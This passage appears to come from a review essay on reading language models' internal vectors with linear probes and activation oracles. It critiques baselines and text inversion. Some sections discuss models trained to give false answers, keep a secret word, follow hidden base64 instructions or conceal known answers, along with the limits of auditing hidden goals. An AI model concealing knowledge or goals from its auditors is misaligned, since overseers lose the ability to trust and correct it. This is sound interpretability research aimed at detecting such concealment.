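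These results are encouraging for detecting false answers, but transfer from Alice to Bob does not by itself show whether the decoder reads the model's judgment or has learned the task. A decoder that judged a review from its words would give the right answer under either name, even if the model had never judged the review. A linear decoder is less likely to have learned to do arithmetic. In arithmetic, however, the vectors may contain the correct answer because the model needs it to work out Bob's false one. The most direct way to check whether 52 is Bob's answer is to compute 42 and add 1 to the first digit.

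### What natural text lacks

Quirky models are ordinary language models further trained to make errors that follow a known rule, while still answering correctly for Alice. A model that makes a mistake it wasn't trained to make may not have the right answer anywhere in its vectors, so a decoder's 89% with Alice and Bob is not an estimate of how often it would correct such mistakes.

The counterfactual baseline is even harder to transfer. Jin and Rinard point out that using it for a decoder of parts of speech would require knowing what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Relabelling "dog" in existing text isn't enough, because the argument requires a world that generates different text. A researcher also can't list which facts a web-sized collection of text determines and which it leaves open. Jin and Rinard could do this for their own training data only by assuming that it covered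 every combination of start grid and program.

Training larger models on a game does not remove these limits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without supervision. The finding therefore isn't peculiar to one small network. But predicting legal moves depends heavily on the board, whereas a model of natural text can often predict the next word without working out the situation the text describes. Natural text also has no list of legal continuations to check an edit against.

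Arithmetic allows a partial version of the counterfactual test. A researcher could swap the meanings of the digits 3 and 7, so that "17 + 25" stands for 13 + 25, and train a second decoder to output 38 from the same vector. If the vector held the digits only as arbitrary symbols, the real and altered sums should be about equally hard to decode. But a language model may already represent the digits in numerical order, as the circular probe on Gemma suggests, and the swap would disrupt that order. The real sum could then be easier to decode even if the model had never added the numbers.

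## Tests on changed inputs and on questions the model answers wrongly

Researchers can edit an ordinary English input so that its correct label changes, or add misleading words that leave the label unchanged, even though they can't give English a second hidden history as Jin and Rinard did with their grid world. A decoder that reads the property from the vectors should label the edited input correctly, while one that relies on an accidental pattern in its training data often won't.

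Suppose every training problem with a sum above 40 contained the word "total" and every other problem contained "altogether". A decoder could then tell large sums from small ones by detecting the word, and swapping the words would reveal this. But this test, like a control task, can't detect a decoder that has learned to add. And if the swap also causes the model to confuse large and small sums, a decoder that reads the model correctly will give the wrong label.

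### A robot with a new instruction

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They wanted to know whether its vectors encode how far the robot has got with its task. For moment $t$ of a successful demonstration of length $T$, they defined progress as the share of time remaining,

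$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

so it falls from 1 to 0. They call a property "weakly decodable" if a linear decoder can predict it on new examples of the same kind. It is "strongly decodable" if the same decoder, without retraining, still gives the right value after a change to an input that the property depends on.

Their first decoder used the vectors at layer 0, averaged over all tokens, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. It also passed a control with shuffled labels. They then changed the object in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", but kept the images of a robot moving the pear. The decoder's output hardly changed, although the robot was no longer making progress on the task it had been given.

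The choice of layer may explain this failure. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' notation, layer 0 is the input to the first block, where the model has not yet combined the images with the instruction. The averaged vector is the sum of an image part and a text part, so changing the noun shifts a linear decoder's output by an amount that doesn't depend on the picture. A linear decoder at this layer therefore could not have detected whether the robot was holding the fruit named in the instruction, even if later layers represented this.

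They next trained a decoder at layer 10 and included swapped instructions, which they labelled as no progress ($\tau = 1$). Adding these examples wasn't enough, because the decoder could fit them by raising its output overall. So they paired the two instructions at each moment and penalised the decoder unless its outputs differed by a margin that grew during the demonstration. The new decoder's output stayed near 1 for swapped instructions and followed progress for the original ones, but its $R^2$ was only 0.33. They attribute the drop partly to the rough labels and partly to layer 10, where progress is harder to decode.

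This doesn't meet the paper's own definition of strong decodability, because the decoder was tested on the same kind of change it was trained on. It may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene. A better test would change something else, such as where the robot should put the fruit.

It is also unclear what the decoders should have output. When Bhardwaj and colleagues let the robot act on swapped instructions in a fruit-picking task, it reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes, ignoring the new noun just as the first decoder had. If "progress" means progress on what the robot is actually doing, the first decoder may have been the more accurate of the two.

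### Queries with misleading words

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained linear decoders to predict three binary labels for a user's query: whether it requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as a calculation, and whether it requires a change to something such as a booking. The decoders read the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and 1,600 training queries, they got all three labels right on 94.02% of 920 ordinary test queries. Three text baselines got 83% to 86%.

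The researchers also built 220 queries whose wording suggests a wrong label for one property. One query mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is in the query. GPT-5 wrote the candidate queries. To help check for ambiguity, Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended labels.

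The first three columns below show accuracy on the property that each query was designed to confuse, and the fourth combines them.

| Method | Outside information | Processing | Change | Targeted property | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61.04 | 44.29 | 79.45 | 61.82 | 38.64 |
| Words and character strings | 64.94 | 44.29 | 76.71 | 62.27 | 35.91 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 55.84 | 55.71 | 75.34 | 62.27 | 37.27 |
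| Decoders on Llama | 72.73 | 67.14 | 97.26 | 79.09 | 60.45 |

The decoders on Llama clearly used more than the cues available to these baselines. But their accuracy on all three labels fell from 94% to 60%, so they also relied on wording that the new queries made misleading. They did best on the "changes" label, whose rule depends on explicit verbs such as "book". On the "processing" label they got only two thirds right, where guessing would get about half.

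The baselines also don't show whether the frozen model or the decoder classified the queries, since a stronger baseline could predict the labels from the query alone. Decoders trained on representations from three other models of similar size got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of the misleading queries, about the same as with Llama. This suggests that the decoders used general information about the query's meaning, which all four models provide, and learned the categories from their training labels.

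### Where a chain of reasoning goes wrong

In written reasoning, a step's position is itself a cue. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how much this cue can help a decoder. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters attempt hard mathematics problems, and divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. From many of these steps, they had the model continue several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In some failed solutions, this share starts above 0.1 but at some step falls to 0.1 or below and stays there. The decoder's task was to find that step.

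Fatal steps tend to come late, with a median position 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A rule that uses only the number of steps $L$ can therefore do quite well:

$$\hat t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big).$$

With $f = 0.75$ and 21 steps, it predicts step 15. Subhnil and colleagues fitted $f$ on other problems and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal step.

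On 2,289 failed solutions from the smaller model, a decoder trained to point to the fatal step was right 46.3% of the time, and the length rule was right 46.9% of the time. The decoder didn't beat the rule in any of 10 training runs. On a second set of labels, the decoder scored 42.9% and the rule 44.6%. For the larger model, the only decoder tested was one that estimates the chance of recovery at each step. It scored 42.9% or 40.5%, depending on its inputs, while the rule scored 50.3%. The decoders would have looked much better if they had been compared only with a random choice of step.

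Position doesn't account for everything the vectors contain. On about a third of the solutions, either the decoder or the rule succeeded, but not both. The average of five decoders beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training schemes. A separate decoder, trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, gave lower scores at fatal steps than at other steps. When Subhnil and colleagues compared only steps at similar positions, the difference remained for the larger model. They detected no difference for the smaller one, but had about a tenth as many solutions to compare.

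Problems with the data may also have made the decoders look worse than they should. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per step, and in about half of the solutions, the vector recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The results are strong evidence that these decoders can't locate failures, but only weak evidence that the information is absent from the vectors.

What a decoder seems to reveal about different kinds of failure can depend on how it was trained. On the larger model, Subhnil and colleagues compared failures that had a fatal step with failures that stayed recoverable to the end. The decoder trained on final correctness scored the failure with a fatal step higher in 76% of pairs. Another decoder, which read the same layers but was trained partly on the success rates of continuations, did so in only 40%.

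Predicting whether an answer will be correct has further confounds. The final-correctness decoder had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds question difficulty to the baseline and finds that hidden vectors from early in the reasoning then improve predictions across questions only slightly. They still help to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the difference.

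### Decoders that beat the model's answer

A decoder sometimes gives the right answer when the model doesn't, as with the quirky models. The model's representations may contain the answer even though the model doesn't output it, or the decoder may have learned from its labels how to compute an answer that the model had not computed.

Choo and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they asked Llama to classify the 920 ordinary queries in words. Llama got all three labels right on 68.04% of them, and the decoders did so on 94.02%. The gap was 18 points for outside information and only 1 point for changes. Whether a query needs outside information is partly a matter of convention, since a model may or may not remember a footballer's current club. The decoders could learn the researchers' convention from 1,600 training examples, while Llama's prompt contained the definitions and four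 examples, so this gap is weak evidence of knowledge that Llama fails to express.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a more careful case for hidden knowledge of facts. For each question $q$, they collect correct and incorrect answers and form the set $\Omega$ of all pairs with one of each. A scoring method $S$ gets credit for every pair in which it scores the correct answer $a$ above the incorrect answer $\tilde a$:

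$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal vectors ranks answers better than every score computed from its output probabilities. The experiment compared a linear decoder with only three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

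One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of "True" ranked five, and the decoder ranked all eight.

The researchers took several precautions to keep the decoder from learning the answers itself. They asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. They removed questions that contained their own answers, and filtered the training questions so that they would not reveal facts needed in the test. They also trained the decoder mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. This was meant to teach the decoder how the model represents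 correctness without teaching it new facts. Ranking answers to the same question also prevents the decoder from scoring better just by recognising easy questions.

The decoder ranked answers better than all three output scores did for every combination of three models and four kinds of fact. Its relative advantage over the best output score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For about 9% of the roughly 1,700 test questions, the decoder ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

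A linear decoder can hardly have learned who makes a particular bus from questions about other products, so this is good evidence that the models contain facts they rarely state. But the decoder could have learned what correct answers tend to look like. In the Volvo example, preferring answers that share a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly, and spouses often share a surname. This shortcut seems less useful for authors and record labels, where the decoder also did better than the output scores, but a baseline that measured the overlap between question and answer would help show whether the shortcut explains the results.

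The practical gain was smaller. When Gekhman and colleagues used the decoder to choose among 1,000 generated answers, its choice was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever the model had failed to generate it raised the decoder's accuracy to 32.0%.

### A model that always says yes

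A model's answers can also fail to reflect what it has computed because it is strongly biased toward one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The main test had 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, each made by one change to a valid conclusion. Another 503 invalid conclusions were made using fixed rules. The model output "YES" for all 1,703.

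The researchers measured the decoder by its AUC (also called AUROC), the fraction of valid-invalid pairs in which the valid conclusion scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If two valid conclusions score 9 and 7 and two invalid ones score 8 and 5, the valid one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC applies the same idea as $K_q$ across a whole dataset.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to all four scores leaves it at 0.75, but a rule that gives "yes" for any score above 10 would then give "yes" for all four and be right on two. The scores can therefore contain a lot of information that is lost in the yes-or-no answers.

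The conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear decoder on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each structure in turn.

| What provides the score | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.500 |
| Vectors from a separate text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
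| The model's preference for "YES" over "NO" | 0.887 |
| Linear decoder on the model's vectors | 0.964 |

The decoder's 0.964 is for the 1,200 balanced trials. On all 1,703, it reached 0.968.

The fourth row explains most of the gap between the decoder and the model's answers. Before it answers, the model gives "YES" and "NO" a score each, and the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions. But the difference was always positive, so the model always gave the same answer. On average, it was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold where the answer would change. Moving this threshold to a value fitted on other structures raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4%). The decoder was still more accurate, at 89.8%, but most of what it found was already in the model's output scores. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters,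 the decoder's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the output scores.

This doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure compares answers to the same question, and shifting all the scores by the same amount can't change which answer scores higher. They also included a score much like the preference for "YES", and the decoder still did better. Recalling an obscure fact may differ from checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt.

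The decoder's high AUC also overstates how well it detected whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A decoder still reached 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them, presumably because many altered conclusions sound implausible on their own. For conclusions that negated a sentence, the AUC was 0.933 without the premises. For conclusions that exchanged who did what to whom, it was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The exchanges are much better evidence that the vectors reflect whether the conclusion follows, although there were only 46 of them.

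Villuri and colleagues removed plausibility as a cue in a second task, where an ant follows written moves on a grid and the model has to check the ant's final position. Each false position was the true end of another path, and a decoder that saw only the position scored 0.500. When it also saw the moves, it scored 0.704 on paths of two or three steps and 0.581 on longer ones. The low score on longer paths suggests that the decoder couldn't follow the moves by itself and depended on what the small model had worked out.

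Finally, they had models write the conclusions themselves, as in many earlier studies of whether a model's answers are correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a decoder on hidden vectors. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could easily recognise.

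### When another model's vectors work as well

On the same logic trials, vectors from Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, gave an AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.964 for Qwen. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a decoder trained on Qwen and applied to Phi, but they presumably trained a new one on Phi's vectors. Qwen's vectors have 1,024 numbers and Phi's have 3,072, so the same linear decoder can't read both.

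Phi's result is compatible with Qwen also having the answer, since whether a conclusion follows is a fact about the text that both models can compute. Phi answered 92.1% of the questions correctly when asked, so its vectors can be expected to contain the answer. But its result shows that the text baselines, at 0.642 and 0.759, were far below what a capable model can extract from the same text. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that the decoder found an answer Qwen had computed. The decoder may instead have learned to classify validity from general information about meaning and plausibility that most language models provide. Qwen's own preference for "YES" is better evidence, because it reached 0.887 without any trained decoder.

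Comparing the results with those from a second model's vectors matters more when the label concerns one particular model, such as whether it will answer a question correctly. If the second model's vectors predict the first model's errors equally well, the decoder may only be detecting hard questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information, which any model can get from the question, from private information about a model's own state, such as whether it recalled a fact.

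Another test is to remove knowledge from the model and check whether the method still finds it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, uses a model's internal states to identify which of several candidate answers it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions whose answers the models didn't know. Recognition stayed high when a model concealed an answer it knew, but fell to the level of unknown questions after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the knowledge. A reader that had learned the answers itself, or was using cues in the wording, should have kept working because the questions hadn't changed. Unlearning might have disturbed the vectors enough to make the knowledge unreadable without erasing it, but the drop still shows that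 the method depended on the model's state as well as on the text.

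## Language models as decoders

Most of the decoders described so far choose from a fixed list of labels, so the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A language model used as a decoder can take any question in ordinary English. It receives vectors recorded from another model, called the target, and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", then writes an answer. The Predictive Concept Decoders of Huang and colleagues work like this, except that they first compress the vectors into a few concepts.

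When the decoder is a language model, it is much harder to tell whether it reads the answer from the target model's vectors or has learned to do the task itself, because a language model can already add numbers and name the currency of the United States. If it can recover the words of the input from the vectors, which researchers call text inversion, it can answer many questions about that input without using anything the target model computed.

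### How the decoders are trained

To train such a decoder, researchers need vectors paired with questions whose answers they already know. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) put the answers in the target's system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. In their training conversations, this prompt specifies how the assistant should behave, for example like a pirate. The decoder receives vectors from the system prompt, the user's message, or both the user's message and the reply, and learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. Pan and colleagues report that the decoder did better than competing probes at uncovering hidden system prompts and at extracting facts about a named subject.

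Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much wider mixture of tasks. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target model. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the vectors came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. At an early layer, the researchers add one recorded vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

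$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The fraction scales $v_i$ to length one without changing its direction, and multiplying by $\|h_i\|$ makes it as long as the vector already there. Vectors from different layers can differ greatly in length, and this rescaling removes that difference. An earlier version replaced $h_i$ instead of adding to it, and some vectors inside the oracle then grew 100,000-fold during training.

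The mixture had a million examples.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the recorded passage |
| Seven classification datasets | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a review is positive |
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | An answer in a sentence or a few words |

The context-prediction examples came from web text and chat logs. The oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens according to the paper's main text, or up to 50 according to its appendix. In half of the examples it had to reproduce text that came before the recorded vectors, so about 300,000 examples trained it directly in a form of text inversion. For classification, Karvonen and colleagues used a single vector in two thirds of the examples, because an oracle given vectors for the whole text could often recover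 the text and classify the text itself.

### Information that is not in the text

An oracle can't get information by text inversion if the text doesn't contain it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on target models that had learned new information through further training. They trained the oracles only on vectors from the original models, so the oracles couldn't have learned that information during their own training.

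In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers recorded vectors while a user demanded the word, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow instructions hidden in the prompt in base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. This second result is weaker evidence that the oracle can access the target's own knowledge, because anyone who recovers the base64 string can decode it, even though the paper describes the secret as absent from the input.

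For a third test, they invented 100 people, gave each one six attributes such as a favourite food, and trained targets on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The recorded prompt gave only the person's name, as in "My name is Maria Silva." On the openly available models, oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies of the same models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the larger training mixture gave it no clear advantage over smaller ones.

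A given value, such as pizza, often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always guessing the same food would usually score below 14%. The result is therefore good evidence that the oracles read some information from the vectors that wasn't in the text. The oracles also missed a lot, since the targets gave the right attribute over 80% of the time when asked open-ended questions. But the targets' accuracy fell to near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the vectors may not have held the facts in an easily usable form.

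### What a model given only the text can do

The tests in most earlier work did not separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated a common test with an input-only baseline. In this test, the target reads a text that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the decoder has to name something related to it, such as the currency. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no vectors. They also tested Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a model's prompt without training the model to read it.

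| Share of correct answers, average of six categories | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Decoder trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained decoder was no better on average than a model that never received a vector. With Llama, it did significantly better on athletes' sports (0.84 versus 0.76) and positions (0.66 versus 0.59). The scoring may explain this, because it looked for the answer only in the first 20 tokens and so penalised long-winded replies. Success on these questions is no evidence either way about whether the decoder used what the target had computed, because the text and general knowledge are enough to answer them.

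To test whether text inversion was feasible, Li and colleagues then trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million short passages to reconstruct each passage from its vectors at layer 15. They used it to reconstruct the test prompts and gave the resulting text to an ordinary Llama, which answered the questions. Its accuracy again averaged about 0.64. They write that answering from reconstructed text always did better than reading the vectors when both methods used only layer 15, but their results show it doing worse on athletes' positions (0.58 versus 0.68) and sports (0.76 versus 0.83). On average the two methods were close, so the vectors held enough of the text for a decoder to succeed by reconstructing it.

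Reconstruction from a single vector was less accurate. Answers based on these reconstructions matched Patchscopes on about half of the categories and were far worse on others, such as a star's constellation. This gives some support to training oracles on single vectors, which make text inversion harder but not impossible.

### Whose knowledge the answer reflects

Li and colleagues also built PersonaQA, the test with invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. It has three versions. In the first, a person's attributes fit the name, so someone with a Spanish name is likely to come from a Spanish-speaking country. The second shuffles the attributes among the people. The third, called Fantasy, uses made-up names and attributes. The researchers trained Llama on biographies from each version, then asked decoders about the people, using vectors from prompts that didn't contain the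 answers.

| Share of correct answers, average of six attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LatentQA decoder did reasonably well only when the name was a good clue. When it read vectors from the target that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers agreed better with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones, although that target had never learned the originals. So it was probably recovering the name and guessing from its own associations. Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled version, but it produces one answer for each layer and counts as correct if any of them is right. It succeeded mostly on sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers.

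The zeros for Fantasy are harder to interpret because a decoder that has never encountered a made-up food may be unable to name it even if the vector identifies it clearly. The researchers therefore trained the decoder itself on a larger set of Fantasy people with at most ten possible values for each attribute. Its accuracy then averaged 0.24, about the same as a linear probe on the target's vectors (0.25).

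They also gave this decoder vectors from an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on the Fantasy people. Its accuracy was still 0.27, though it can't have read the attributes from those vectors. The researchers argue that a faithful decoder would have scored zero, but that standard is too strict, because guessing at random from a list of ten or fewer values would be right at least a tenth of the time. Still, the decoder should have been clearly more accurate with the target that had been trained on these people, and it wasn't.

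These failures are consistent with the 14% that Karvonen and colleagues report. They also used shuffled attributes, but they had to build their own copy of the dataset, trained their oracles on far more varied tasks, and used real foods and games that an oracle could name. Training on system prompts alone seems to give a decoder little ability to read the knowledge stored in a target model, and broader training seems to give it some.

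### Vague answers and invented details

A decoder can also do well on a benchmark without being useful to a researcher who doesn't know the answer. In March 2026, Jakkli and colleagues reported that activation oracles often invented details or gave answers too general to disprove. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of this to the LatentQA questions. Many of these ask about fine details of a complicated prompt, and the vectors may not hold the answer in a readable form. A decoder that has to answer anyway learns to guess or to give an answer vague enough to be partly right.

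They built a new set of questions from the target's own written reasoning. Another language model splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the vectors for that part. For example, the question might be which method the target will try next.

The researchers also took vectors from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained context prediction on text the target had written instead of web pages, and doubled the strength of the injected vectors. To measure the effect, they assembled AObench, a set of eleven tests with scores adjusted so that chance performance scores zero.

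| Change, made alone to the original recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| New questions instead of LatentQA | 0.310 |
| Context prediction on the target's own text | 0.274 |
| All four changes together | 0.435 |

The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain but still a low score. The new questions at first led the oracle to invent more details, because making specific claims gave it more chances to be wrong. The score for avoiding invented details then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as the researchers added the other changes. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks for which a linear probe was available, the oracles matched the probe but never clearly beat it.

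Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed also helped. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This makes an oracle's answers more trustworthy when the truth is unknown, although the check misses mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

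Scoring partly explains some of the earlier complaints. On a task about detecting flattery, the original oracle nearly always answered "No", much as Villuri and colleagues' model always answered "YES". The oracle's answers were right half the time, but scoring it by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" gave an AUC of 0.83.

The new questions may not prevent text inversion. The target computes its vectors from the text of the first part, so a decoder that recovered this text could make the same predictions if it had the target's abilities. Bauer and colleagues trained a version that received all the text the target had read instead of its vectors, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and do not consider it strong evidence, since they ran it once, early in the project. It is still the most relevant baseline, and a careful version of it would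 be more informative than further gains on the benchmark. In a related test of theirs, the oracle receives vectors from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and has to give suitably different answers. This test rules out an oracle that recovers only those tokens, but not one that also recovers the earlier text.

### A word the oracle no longer names

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a target's own vectors can make it worse at reading that target. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). For each version, they trained an oracle on its vectors, using the same questions as for an ordinary oracle. They then tested each oracle on versions with the same secret word and on versions with a different one.

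The table shows results for targets trained to give helpful hints in the word game, with no ordinary conversations mixed in. A second language model judged whether an answer was at least close in meaning to the correct word, such as "banner" for "flag".

| Vectors used to train the oracle | Exact word | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|
| From the original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| From a target with a different word | 71% | 86% |
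| From a target with the same word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word it was trained on. When a target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" but a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in every vector during training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

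The vectors still contained the information, since the ordinary oracle named the word from them. Some of its success could come from text inversion, because many of the vectors came from replies that contained hints. But the oracle also did well with hint-giving targets when the researchers forced the reply to be a neutral phrase such as "I understand."

Bersia and Gaintseva then tested whether the secret word could be read from the internal vectors of the oracle that failed to name it. On vectors from hints, a linear probe near the end of the "leaf" oracle identified the target's secret word 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary oracle. Guessing would give 20%. When they passed the same internal vectors through the oracle's output step, "leaf" typically ranked 8,788th among all possible tokens, compared with 3rd for the ordinary oracle.

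The 93.0% calls for some caution because the same ten targets supplied both the training and the test examples, so the probe could have learned to recognise each target by some other trace of that target's training. The researchers raise this concern about their probes on the targets, and it also applies to their probes on the oracles. The probe also read vectors averaged over the oracle's whole answer, so it could have picked up a near miss such as "foliage".

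In a further experiment that doesn't depend on the probe, the researchers removed only the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle. This raised the probability of the secret word more consistently than removing the changes from earlier or later layers did. The oracle therefore still received the information but failed to turn it into an answer. An auditor who asks an oracle about a model's hidden goals and gets no useful reply can't conclude that the model has none.

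### Questions about a single embedding

Text inversion is a flaw only if the goal is to learn about the target's own processing. Someone who stores an image as a compact vector may just want to know how much of the image the vector preserves. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a small language model. A frozen embedding model turns each image into one vector, called an embedding. An adapter with two linear layers and a nonlinear step between them converts the embedding into the equivalent of one token. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, takes that token and a question as input and writes the answer.

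For each embedding model, the researchers train the adapter and all of Qwen's weights on 738,000 conversations about images. They then test on 900 questions, 300 each about natural images, text in photographs, and documents such as charts and receipts.

Seven embedding models scored between 28.25 and 33.21 out of 100. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 32.92, but a control decoder trained without any embedding scored 21.96 from the question alone, so about two thirds of the score required no information about the image. Replacing the embeddings with zeros gave 20.25, and swapping them between images gave 21.13. The best scores were 62.67 on natural images, 23.67 on text in photographs and 15.19 on documents, where the answer is often an exact word or number.

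In a second version, the embedding model receives the question along with the image. The best score rose to 65.56, still well below the 84.30 of a model with 2 billion parameters that receives the image itself. When the questions given to the embedding model were swapped but the decoder still received the right one, the score fell to 25.60. The embedding must therefore have held information selected for the question the embedding model received. It could have held the finished answer, in which case the score measures how well the embedding model answers questions more than how much of the image it keeps.

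The scores also depend on how well the decoder has learned to use the representations. A decoder with 1.7 billion parameters gained about 2 points over the small one on development questions. In an earlier version of the benchmark, training on all the conversations instead of 25,000 of them raised the score from 30.68 to 57.01. The clearest example is CLIP, an older model that produces separate vectors for images and text. Its score fell from 28.25 to 4.97 when the decoder received a question vector along with the image vector. The image vector still contained the same information, and a decoder without any image information scores much higher than 4.97, so the decoder must have caused the drop. Li and colleagues are right to define their measure as the information that a fixed decoder can recover, which is similar to the usable information of Xu and colleagues.

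### Descriptions that have to reproduce the vector

All of these decoders need questions with known answers, at least for part of their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using the vector itself as the label. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. The verbalizer, written $AV$, receives a vector $h$ from the target and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor, $AR$, receives only the description and has to produce the vector. Training both together minimises the average squared error

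$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big].$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning instead, because its output is a sequence of separate words. It writes several descriptions of each vector, and training makes those that allow a better reconstruction more probable.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, and two untrained copies of the target produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each vector. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable language. The reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the vectors' variance after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

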